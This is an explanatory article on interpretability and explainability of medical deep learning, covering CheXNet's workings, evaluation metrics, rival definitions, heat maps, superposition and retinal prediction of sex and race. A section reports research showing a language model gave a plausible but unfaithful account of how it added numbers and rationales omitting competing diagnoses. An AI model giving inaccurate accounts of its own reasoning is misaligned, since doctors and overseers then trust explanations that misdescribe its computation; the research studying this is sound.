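# Explainability and interpretability of deep learning in medicine, and whether trust requires explanation

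## How a deep learning model reaches a medical prediction

A deep learning model is a many-layered network of simple computing units that turns an input, such as a chest X-ray, into an output, such as a probability of pneumonia. The units' numerical settings are learned from examples rather than written by a programmer. In medicine, these models work on scans, heart tracings and health records, and they match or beat specialists on some narrow tasks. Their developers usually cannot explain a particular output in medical terms, which is why doctors, ethicists and engineers disagree about how far to trust them. The disagreement involves two kinds of understanding. Interpretability is knowing which parts of a model drive a decision, and explainability is the model's capacity to report its own reasoning in terms its user understands.

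The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before companies may sell them, keeps a public list of devices that use artificial intelligence, including deep learning. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the list up to June 2026, including 335 from 2025. Radiology accounts for 76.2% of the total. Some of the software flags abnormalities on scans, some analyses electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and some detects polyps in the bowel. Authorisation only permits a company to sell a device, so the count is a poor measure of how many hospitals use the software.

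### One X-ray through a network

A typical recent example is DeepHealth's chest X-ray model, which detects and locates suspected abnormalities. It received FDA clearance in September 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Companies seldom publish how such products work internally. An older research model, CheXNet, is easier to follow because Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) described it step by step in *CheXNet*. It takes one frontal chest X-ray and outputs a probability of pneumonia.

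The X-ray enters the network as a grid of brightness values. Rajpurkar and colleagues shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 50,176 numbers. The first layer slides a small window of numbers, called weights, across this grid. At every position, it multiplies each pixel by the weight over it and adds up the products. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have the values 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, and the weights are −1, 0 and 1. The weighted sum is 0.7, which marks a change from dark to bright. The same weights give 0 over a uniform patch, and −0.7 if the pixel values are reversed so that they change from bright to dark.

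The network then applies a non-linear function, usually one that replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so the −0.7 becomes 0. Without this step, extra layers would add nothing, because a stack of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum. The step allows a later layer to respond to one pattern only where another is also present.

The second layer then does to the first layer's results what the first did to the pixels, and so on through CheXNet's 121 layers. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, describe the effect as a hierarchy in which each level is more abstract than the last: roughly, edges first, then textures and shapes. By the end the network has reduced the image to 1,024 numbers. A final weighted sum turns these into one number, z, and a last formula squeezes z into the range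 from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The output p is 0.5 when z is 0, 0.88 when z is 2, and 0.05 when z is −3. This number is the entire prediction, and the program computes it without using a definition of pneumonia.

### How training sets the weights

A network of this design has roughly seven million weights. Rajpurkar and colleagues started with weights that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then adjusted these weights on 98,637 chest X-rays, each labelled as pneumonia or no pneumonia.

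The adjustment needs a measure of error, called the loss. For an X-ray labelled as pneumonia, the basic loss is −log p, where p is the model's output. An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an output of 0.1 gives 2.3, so confident mistakes produce large losses. For an X-ray without pneumonia, the loss is −log(1 − p). The training program computes the loss for 16 images at a time and uses calculus to find whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce it. It then moves every weight a small step in that direction and repeats the process with the next 16 images. Rajpurkar and colleagues cut the step size tenfold whenever the loss on a separate set of 6,351 images stopped falling, and they kept the version of the model with the lowest loss on that set.

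People choose the model's design, training examples and loss function, but they don't choose the individual weights or write rules such as "look for a white patch in the lower lobe". Borra and colleagues point out that older computer-aided diagnosis did work roughly that way, using features that engineers specified by hand.

Training reinforces any pattern that helps predict the labels, but the labels may not record exactly what one wants to predict. CheXNet's labels came from software that extracted disease names from radiologists' written reports. The network therefore learned to predict what that software would find in the report, which is close to predicting pneumonia but not the same.

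### Scores and sentences

CheXNet outputs a probability of pneumonia and a heatmap marking the areas of the X-ray that most indicate it. A second version outputs a probability for each of fourteen chest conditions. A doctor who wants to know why a probability is 0.88 can look at where the heatmap is brightest, but neither version can give a reason in words.

Language models use the same weights, sums, and non-linear steps, but their output is a probability for every possible next fragment of text. A program selects a fragment, appends it, and runs the network again until it has produced a sentence or a whole report. A user can therefore ask for reasons and get them in words, but those words may not match the computation that produced the diagnosis.

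FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its advisers, distinguishes generative models, which create new content such as text or images, from non-generative ones, which classify images, outline structures in them or predict risks. FDA staff write that non-generative models are generally reproducible, even when nobody can fully explain them. Generative models may give different outputs for the same input, and they can produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations.

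A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive, after August 2026, that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. Some of these devices, as Alshahrani notes, use AI to reconstruct images or reduce noise inside scanners rather than to output a score or a label. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists two generative candidates, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, which draft report text from a chest X-ray for a radiologist to check. Both received the FDA's Breakthrough designation in 2026, which eases development and review but does not permit marketing. A lawyer who advises companies in this field told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on sale are for work that falls outside device rules, such as administration.

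### Who makes the decision

The same network can be used for decision support or autonomously. In decision support, a clinician weighs the output against what else is known about the patient and decides what to do. In autonomous use, the output leads to action without a clinician's decision on that case.

American law already considers whether decision-support software makes its reasons available. Some of this software is exempt from device regulation under conditions that the FDA interprets in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists among these conditions that the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them. Software that fails this condition is regulated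 as a device, but it may still be decision support rather than autonomous software.

Fully autonomous use is rare, and the reported cases come with qualifications. The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*, which relays Bloomberg and a state web page, describes a pilot in Utah that began in October 2026. In the pilot, a company's AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams based on a facial scan. The company's founder says the AI now makes the prescribing decision itself. But the agreement with the state requires two physicians to approve every prescription for the first four weeks, which would ordinarily count as decision support. The founder's description starts to fit in the later stages, when approval is replaced by review after the fact and then by monthly checks.

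In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable. They complain that many arguments for requiring explainability treat a doctor's use of an unexplainable model as if the model were deciding alone. They find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but the case against all unexplainable tools much less so.

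### How people measure whether a model works

A model's sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears. If 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the model flags 80 of those 100 and clears 810 of the other 900, its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. The remaining 90 patients without pneumonia get false alarms, so more than half of the model's 170 alarms are wrong, even though both percentages look good.

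Both figures depend on a threshold. CheXNet outputs a probability, and somebody has to choose the level above which it counts as a "yes". A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) avoids this choice by summarising performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. CheXNet's AUC for pneumonia was 0.768, so it gave the patient with pneumonia the higher score in about 77 of every 100 such pairs.

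CheXNet became known for the claim that it outperforms radiologists, which is based on another measure, the F1 score. This combines sensitivity with precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and comes to 0.59 in the example above. Four radiologists labelled 420 X-rays, and Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each radiologist and the model against the others' labels. The model scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, although one scored 0.442. The radiologists had no patient histories or side views, both of which they would often have in practice. The comparison was fair but covered a narrow task, and the low scores of both the model and the radiologists mainly show how much radiologists disagree about pneumonia.

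Calibration asks whether the probabilities mean what they appear to mean. Among 100 patients who each get a score of 0.30, about 30 should turn out to have the disease. A high AUC does not guarantee this: halve every score and the AUC stays exactly the same, while the probabilities become nonsense. CheXNet is a useful warning here. Because pneumonia was uncommon in the training images, Rajpurkar and colleagues gave errors on the pneumonia cases extra weight in the loss. The algebra of that loss has an odd consequence. If 2% of training images show pneumonia, a network that fits the loss perfectly will output 0.5 for a patient whose real chance is 2%, and about 0.84 for one whose real chance is 10%. The output still ranks patients properly, but a doctor who read it as a plain probability would be badly misled. (The fourteen-condition version used an unweighted loss.)

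All of CheXNet's test images came from the same collection as its training images. No patient appeared in both sets, so the model could not simply have memorised the test patients, but the test could not show how well it would perform on images from elsewhere. That requires external validation, which means testing on patients from a source that contributed nothing to training. For example, a model might have an AUC of 0.90 at the hospital that supplied its training data and 0.82 at a second hospital, which would need the lower figure to judge how well the model works on its own patients.

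The usual reason for such a drop is distribution shift, a difference between the patients or equipment a model was trained on and those it is used with. A change in patients alone can make a model's alarms less reliable. If the model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is moved from a hospital where 10% of patients have pneumonia to a clinic where 1% do, it will produce 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones per 1,000 patients, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A change in equipment can also reduce performance. Borra and colleagues report a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres, in which models trained on one manufacturer's scanners or one protocol lost 0.05 of AUC on average when tested on another's. They put five more pairs in every hundred in the wrong order, although the disease had not changed. In an example that Blackman and Veerapen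 quote, a model for diabetic eye disease had surpassed expert ophthalmologists during development, but it could not grade many photographs from a Thai hospital because the lighting was poor.

### What "black box" means

Anyone with a copy of the weights of a model like CheXNet can print all seven million of them, even though such models are often called black boxes. A person could even redo a prediction by hand, though a single X-ray takes nearly three billion multiplications, or about ninety years at one per second. The calculation would produce the same probability the computer gave, but not a reason for it that a doctor could use.

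Blackman and Veerapen argue that people can completely describe the workings of even the most complex algorithm, but the description may be too unwieldy for anyone to understand. By their definition, a black box is a model whose outputs people can observe but whose reasons its users cannot understand. The users are the patient and those involved in the patient's care, so a model may be a black box to them even if an engineer can partly explain it. Commercial secrecy is a separate obstacle. If a company published its model's weights, the secrecy would be gone, but a doctor still couldn't work out the model's reasons by reading seven million numbers.

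## What interpretability and explainability mean

A model is interpretable if someone can examine it and work out which of its parts produced an output. It is explainable if it outputs an account of its own reasoning along with its answer. Many researchers use the two words as synonyms, but a model can have either property without the other.

A model's internal parts, or components, may be units, layers or learned features (patterns of activity inside the network that tend to appear with one concept). People inspect or measure these components, and the model need not output anything beyond its prediction. The model's own account, or self-report, is usually text, and a user can read it without access to the weights.

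A simple scoring model can be interpretable without being explainable. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a hypothetical system that advises doctors on antibiotics for upper respiratory infections. It uses logistic regression, which multiplies each finding (such as fever, cough or swollen lymph nodes) by a fixed coefficient, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability. For one patient, the probability of a bacterial illness is 5–10%, so the system recommends no antibiotics. Anyone with the coefficients can see which findings lowered the probability. But the regression outputs only a number, so a person who wants a reason in words has to write one from the coefficients.

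A language model could be explainable without being interpretable. Suppose it recommends against antibiotics and adds that the cough and runny nose point to a virus. If those findings drove the recommendation, its explanation is accurate, even if nobody has looked inside the model. But the model could output the same sentence when something else, such as the patient's age, drove the recommendation, and the doctor couldn't tell the difference. A fluent reason is therefore weak evidence of explainability. To find out whether a model is explainable, researchers must inspect it or test whether its answers change in the way its stated reasons imply.

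### Rival definitions

Interpretability and explainability have no standard definitions. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) criticizes researchers for calling models interpretable without defining the word, and concludes that it covers several different ideas. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) offers one broad definition. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) instead contrasts models designed to be understandable with attempts to explain black boxes afterwards.

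*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines explainability and interpretability. It is part of NIST's framework for managing AI risks, which the agency is now revising. The FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) share a set of principles, published in MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024). DQS, a certification firm, reports that these principles name logic and explainability as key aspects of transparency. Mihaela van der Schaar, a professor of machine learning and health at Cambridge, suggested the phrase "tailored interpretability" in a 2020 conference talk, according to HealthExec's *Healthcare AI players advised to see explainability as 'tailored interpretability'*.

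| Source | Wording | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Transparency: "how does the model work?" Post-hoc explanation: "what else can the model tell me?" | Both are kinds of interpretability |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Interpretability: "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human" | No line; explaining is part of interpretability |
| Rudin | Interpretable: "constrained in model form". Explainable: "a second (posthoc) model is created to explain the first black box model" | Understandable by design, or explained afterwards |
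| NIST | Explainability: "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation". Interpretability: "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes" | Mechanism, or meaning for the user |
| FDA, Health Canada and MHRA | In paraphrase, from DQS: logic and explainability are key aspects of transparency | Explainability is part of what users should know about a device |
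| Van der Schaar, in HealthExec | Explainability as "tailored interpretability" | One kind of understanding, fitted to different people |

NIST's usage is the most likely to confuse readers because it nearly swaps the two words. In Broniatowski's antibiotic example, the "explanation" is the list of coefficients and the sum they produce. The "interpretation" is that antibiotics will almost certainly not help, may cause unpleasant side effects and could harm others by promoting resistance. Broniatowski argues that the two suit different people. An engineer can use the coefficients to find a fault, while a doctor mostly needs to know what the output means for the patient. Van der Schaar's phrase reflects a similar idea, that clinicians look for the reason behind a treatment, researchers for an idea they can test, and patients for a way to recover.

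Medical imaging researchers have adopted Rudin's contrast. Borra and colleagues use "interpretability" for models that are transparent by design and "explainability" for techniques, such as heat maps, applied to opaque networks. The distinction worked well enough when every explanation of a network came from an outside calculation, but it works less well for language models, which can output reasons themselves. It puts measurements of a model and statements by the model in the same category, as does Lipton's second heading. Doctors have grounds to treat the two differently, because a poor method can make a measurement wrong, while a self-report can be wrong even if the model works exactly as its makers intended.

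Many medical authors do not distinguish interpretability from explainability. Blackman and Veerapen found that "transparency", "intelligibility", "interpretability" and "explicability" overlap with "explainability" to varying degrees, and they had to search for seven variants of the word to find the relevant papers. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of AI-assisted decisions, notes that researchers often use the two main terms interchangeably. Rudin and co-authors complain in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability and vice versa, which makes the literature hard to follow "even for us".

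Doctors and patients who answer surveys probably use "explainable" even more loosely. Someone who agrees that medical AI should be explainable most likely wants reasons, and may not care whether they come from the model's output or an engineer's measurements. Readers can therefore infer very little from the word in a survey or a trial's title. They have to look at what the researchers showed people, which might be a heat map, a list of laboratory values, a paragraph of text, or only a promise that reasons would be available.

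### Faithfulness and plausibility

Explanations can vary independently in faithfulness, which is how closely they match what the model computed, and plausibility, which is how convincing they are to the reader.

Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. Explaining a prediction by saying that asthma lowered the risk would be faithful to the model, but most doctors would find it absurd. The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment and had died less often. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care could have denied patients with asthma the treatment that had protected them. The implausible explanation would be useful because it would prompt a doctor to ask what had gone wrong.

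An explanation can also be plausible without describing how a model made its decision, and this failure is harder to notice. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions in a game and a second model explained the first model's strategy in words. The researchers trained the second model on human players' explanations, so it learned to output what a person might have said in that position, whether or not this matched how the first model chose.

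A close match between two models' outputs doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. Rudin gives the example of software that courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Suppose this software is a black box that uses age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, a second model that uses race could still match most of the black box's predictions. The resulting explanation, that the software predicts an arrest because the person is black, would be false. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

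Rudin also makes a stronger argument, that explanations of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If a second model matched everything the black box computed, the two would be equivalent, and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it misrepresents the black box in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. The argument works against a simple model that stands in for a complicated one on every patient, but it is weaker against a claim about a single decision. "This patient's blood pressure raised the score" can be true without reproducing the rest of the model, though it may leave out a lot.

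Readers can judge an explanation's plausibility by reading it, but usually not its faithfulness. Lipton warns that developers who adjust explanations to satisfy users may end up, deliberately or not, with misleading but plausible ones.

### Four awkward cases

Linear regression is a textbook example of a model that people can understand, but its size matters. Take a logistic regression with ten thousand coefficients. It computes

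z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

where each x is an input, each w is its coefficient, and b is a constant. Each product wx is exactly what that input contributes to the score. Suppose b is 0, and 5,100 inputs each contribute 0.01 while the other 4,900 each contribute −0.01. Then z is 51 − 49 = 2, and the probability is 0.88. Deleting any one input would change the probability by about a tenth of a percentage point. A person with a calculator could check the whole sum in under three hours, against about ninety years for one X-ray through CheXNet, and would still have no short answer to why this patient scored 0.88.

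This regression is interpretable by the definition above, because anyone can find out exactly what each component did. But it is not transparent, meaning simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because a big enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Rudin, who favours simple models, cites research suggesting that people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two. Even a readable coefficient can mislead, as Lipton notes, because flu vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

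MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, is a much clearer example. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built it to advise doctors on serious bacterial infections and which antibiotics to give. It was an expert system that applied several hundred if-then rules written by people. One rule was, roughly, that if an organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is some evidence that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*. When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type "why" instead of answering, and the program would display the rule it was trying to apply.

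MYCIN was therefore both interpretable and explainable. Its developers could inspect every rule, and its answers to "why?" were necessarily faithful because the program read them off the rules it was running. But not every answer was satisfying. William Clancey, a computer scientist who worked on the project, later discussed a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug can permanently stain developing teeth, but the rule didn't include that fact, so MYCIN could report that it had applied the rule but not why the rule was good medicine. A doctor who asks "why?" often wants to know both. Rudin draws the same distinction for modern models, between explaining how a model works and explaining how the world works.

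A heat map fits neither definition, although Blackman and Veerapen call it the prototypical explanation in clinical AI. It is a form of attribution, a score for how much each part of the input influenced an output. Pixels are parts of the input, not components of the model, so a heat map doesn't identify which components drove the decision. It isn't a self-report either, because a separate calculation produces it. A heat map may still be informative. If CheXNet's is brightest outside the lungs, a doctor has good reason to be suspicious.

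A heat map that is bright over the lower right lung doesn't show whether the network responded to fluid, a medical tube, or some texture that no radiologist has a name for. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky gives essentially the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute", so the map can't explain why the network preferred the dog. Lipton notes that changing a single pixel may make an image's map look very different. Heat maps are best treated as evidence about where a model's information came from, which may help someone interpret the model but isn't enough on its own.

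The last awkward case is the doctor. An experienced physician may suspect sepsis immediately on seeing a patient and only afterwards list the reasons, such as skin colour, breathing and confusion. Nobody can check that list by inspecting the physician's neurons. Lipton points out that people may make decisions by one process and explain them by another. He gives the example of college admissions, where officials have credited decisions to virtues such as "leadership". According to journalists and social scientists, these explanations often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

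The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this kind of doubt in 1977. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the position, and when asked directly whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often lack direct access to the causes of their judgements and instead infer a likely cause, much as an observer would. The study didn't involve medical decisions, so it can't show how often doctors are wrong about their own reasons, but it undermines the assumption that a sincere, sensible account must be faithful.

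By these definitions, doctors have very little interpretability. They have something like explainability, but their explanations may not reflect how they reached their decisions. In this they resemble a language model more than MYCIN. If people want medical AI to explain itself as a colleague would, they may be asking for less than they think.

### Tracing a diagnosis inside a language model

Researchers can look inside a language model, unlike a doctor, and compare its stated reasons with its computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024.

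A typical unit in the model responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers couldn't interpret the model by labelling individual units. They trained a replacement model that approximates the original's internal activity using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They inferred what each feature represents from the text that activates it. For a given prompt, they then traced which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the output, removed the weak connections and grouped related features by hand. The result is a diagram of a possible mechanism. To test it, they suppressed a group of features in the original model and checked whether the output changed as the diagram predicted.

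One prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The prompt asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model's most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure, although the prompt did not contain the word "preeclampsia".

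Lindsey and colleagues still found features for preeclampsia active inside the model. Features for the patient's condition and symptoms fed into them. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure, and the other findings contributed much less. The preeclampsia features then activated features for further signs of the disease, including the two signs that the model gave as its most likely answers. Another group of features represented disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which can cause similar pain.

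According to the diagram, the answer depended on the preeclampsia features. When the researchers suppressed them, the features for the related symptoms also became inactive, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the other diagnosis in the diagram, gallbladder and bile duct disorders. This is much stronger evidence than a heat map over the prompt, because it identifies an intermediate step that isn't in the input and shows that changing that step changes the answer.

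The model also produced a written rationale, which stated that the presentation strongly suggested preeclampsia and that visual disturbances would be a critical warning sign. The quoted rationale is faithful to the trace on the main point but incomplete, because it omits the competing diagnosis and how much more the pregnancy counted than the headache.

The result was less clear for another prompt, about a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model answered that a doctor should ask about chest pain, and gave reasons including that chest pain could indicate a heart attack and would change the urgency of the case. The trace included features for heart failure, which received input from the swollen ankles and breathlessness. But the features for acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, got only weak input from any of the listed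 symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model's computation had really included how chest pain would distinguish the two diagnoses. The written rationale doesn't show this uncertainty, and a doctor would probably find it as convincing as the one about preeclampsia.

These are also favourable examples. The researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captures only a small part of the mechanism. The medical prompts had textbook symptoms, and the researchers warn against taking the preeclampsia case as a reason to trust a model's medical answers without human experts. The work establishes that someone can find a medically meaningful step inside a deep learning model and show that an answer depends on it, but not how often that is possible on a hospital ward.

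The clearest mismatch between a self-report and a trace came from simple arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. The model had run two calculations in parallel. One approximated the problem as a number near 36 plus a number near 60 and got about 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

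The last-digit feature also appeared in less obvious places, such as a journal citation where the model had to work out the year of publication from the volume number. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. This is the change expected if the feature was doing addition, as it was, because 6 + 9 ends in 5 and 9 + 9 ends in 8.

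The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, and it does produce 95, but the trace showed the same two parallel calculations as before. The model's explanation was plausible but unfaithful. Most people would probably find the true account ("about 92, and it ends in 5") an odd way to add.

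Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to add as its weights were adjusted to reduce errors on text that involved sums, but it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written. Training didn't require the explanation to match the calculation, and users can't tell from a correct answer whether it does.

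## Why the most accurate models are hard to explain

Lindsey and colleagues often couldn't trace how even a small language model reached its answers. Such models are hard to explain partly because of their size, but also because of how they store information and combine their inputs. These differences mean that a large model can be easier to understand than a tiny one.

CheXNet is relatively small, with seven million weights. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, used networks with 22 million weights to analyse photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. They averaged the outputs of ten such networks, so each prediction depended on about 220 million weights. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, identifies the number of weights as the common factor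 in accounts of why models are opaque. He also attributes opacity to the network's non-linear calculations and to the fact that nobody writes medical knowledge into it explicitly.

The non-linear steps make size much more of a problem. Unlike a coefficient in a regression, a weight in the middle of a deep network has no fixed effect. It may matter a great deal for one patient and not at all for the next, if a later step replaces its result with zero. Theory doesn't help much yet either. Grote notes that deep networks can effectively memorise their training examples and still do well on new ones, and that mathematicians have no widely accepted explanation for this.

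### How units share information

Someone who wants to know where a network represents pneumonia might hope to find a single unit for it. But the information may be spread thinly over many units. Take the 1,024 numbers that CheXNet computes just before its output. Suppose, for illustration, that each is higher in patients with pneumonia by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much values vary between patients. If the values follow a bell curve and vary independently, then

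AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where d is the difference in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a single unit, d is 0.1 and the AUC is 0.53, barely better than a coin toss. Adding up all 1,024 units raises d to 0.1 × √1024 = 3.2 and the AUC to 0.99. An engineer who inspected the units one by one would find nothing worth reporting, and deleting any one of them would hardly change the output.

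One unit can also carry several concepts at once. Networks often have more features to represent than units to represent them with, and researchers call the resulting arrangement superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it with three colours stored in two numbers. The same geometry would work for three findings on a chest X-ray, with each finding assigned a direction in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

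- pacemaker: (1, 0)
- rib fracture: (−0.5, 0.87)
- collapsed lung: (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a finding, a later layer multiplies the two stored numbers by the two numbers in that finding's direction and adds the products. If the patient has only a pacemaker, the result is 1 for the pacemaker and −0.5 for each of the others. The usual non-linear step turns the −0.5s into zeros, so the network recovers the right answer. If the patient has both a pacemaker and a rib fracture, the stored numbers add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the result for each of those two findings is 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme works well as long as the findings seldom occur together. But it would be wrong to label the first number "pacemaker", because it also falls whenever either of the other findings is present.

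A team at Anthropic trained very small networks for *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and found that they adopted arrangements like this without anyone designing them. The networks packed in more features when the features were rarer, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024). Developers might not want to prevent superposition, the review explains, because it lets a network represent more concepts for the same amount of computing. The Anthropic team thought it very unclear how far their results would carry over to real networks. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) notes that the number of features real models use is also poorly understood. There are tools for separating mixed features, including one that Lindsey and colleagues used, but nobody can say how complete the resulting list of features is.

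### When no input has an effect of its own

Interactions between inputs can make even a tiny model confusing. Suppose the risk of a complication is 35% when exactly one of two blood markers is raised and 5% otherwise, and all four combinations of raised and normal markers are equally common.

| | Marker B normal | Marker B raised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker A normal | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Marker A raised | 35% | 5% | 20% |
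| Average | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Neither marker has any effect when averaged over patients. A researcher who tested them one at a time would discard both, even though the two together perfectly separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

No weighted sum of the two markers can capture this pattern, in which risk is high only when exactly one marker is raised. Let A and B be 0 when the marker is normal and 1 when it is raised, and let the score be b + w₁A + w₂B. The two high-risk groups score b + w₁ and b + w₂, and the two low-risk groups score b and b + w₁ + w₂. Both pairs add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂, so the high-risk scores can't both exceed the low-risk ones. A network needs only two hidden units to capture the pattern. One computes A − B, the other computes B − A, and each turns a negative result into zero. Their sum is 1 if exactly one marker is raised and 0 if not.

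Anyone can check this network by hand, but there is still no general answer to how much marker A matters. A raised marker A increases the risk from 5% to 35% if marker B is normal, but lowers it from 35% to 5% if B is also raised. Real interactions are rarely so symmetrical, though something similar could arise if doctors gave intensive treatment only to patients with both markers raised. This network has only one pair of inputs, whereas the 50,176 pixels of a CheXNet image form about 1.26 billion pairs, and a deep network can combine far more than two pixels at a time.

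### Cues that medicine has no name for

Some patterns would be hard to explain even if a network kept each one in its own unit, because doctors have no word for them. Poplin and colleagues trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients to predict risk factors for heart disease, and the networks could also predict a patient's sex. Their AUC for sex was 0.97 both for 12,026 people from UK Biobank, a British research cohort, and for 999 patients of an American eye-screening service. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that eye specialists do no better than chance at this task.

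The result has held up. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) reached an AUC of 0.93 with software that requires no programming. Their model was right about 77% of the time even on photographs that retina specialists had rejected as too poor to grade.

Finding the cue has been much harder. Poplin and colleagues' heat maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But those maps came from separate, smaller networks trained for the purpose, so they are only indirect evidence about the networks that scored 0.97. At a London eye hospital, Korot and colleagues' model correctly classified 85.4% of patients when the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, was healthy, and 69.4% when it was diseased. This suggests that the fovea matters to the prediction, but it doesn't show what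 differs there between men and women.

In *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) made a more systematic attempt. They trained a network to predict sex and used heat maps and similar tools to list possible differences between men and women. They used 100 new photographs to narrow the list and another 400 to test what remained. In men, the area around the optic disc was slightly darker and the blood vessels had more branches. The largest difference was about 0.3 standard deviations. By the formula above, one such difference gives an AUC of 0.58, and reaching 0.97 would take about 79 independent differences of that size. Either the networks used a strong cue that the researchers missed, or they combined dozens of weak ones. In the second case, an accurate explanation would be a list too long for any doctor to use.

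*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for a more troubling attribute. Networks were trained to predict patients' self-reported race, which the paper treats as a social rather than a biological category. AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays and from 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT, and reached 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists generally believe that identifying race from such images is almost impossible.

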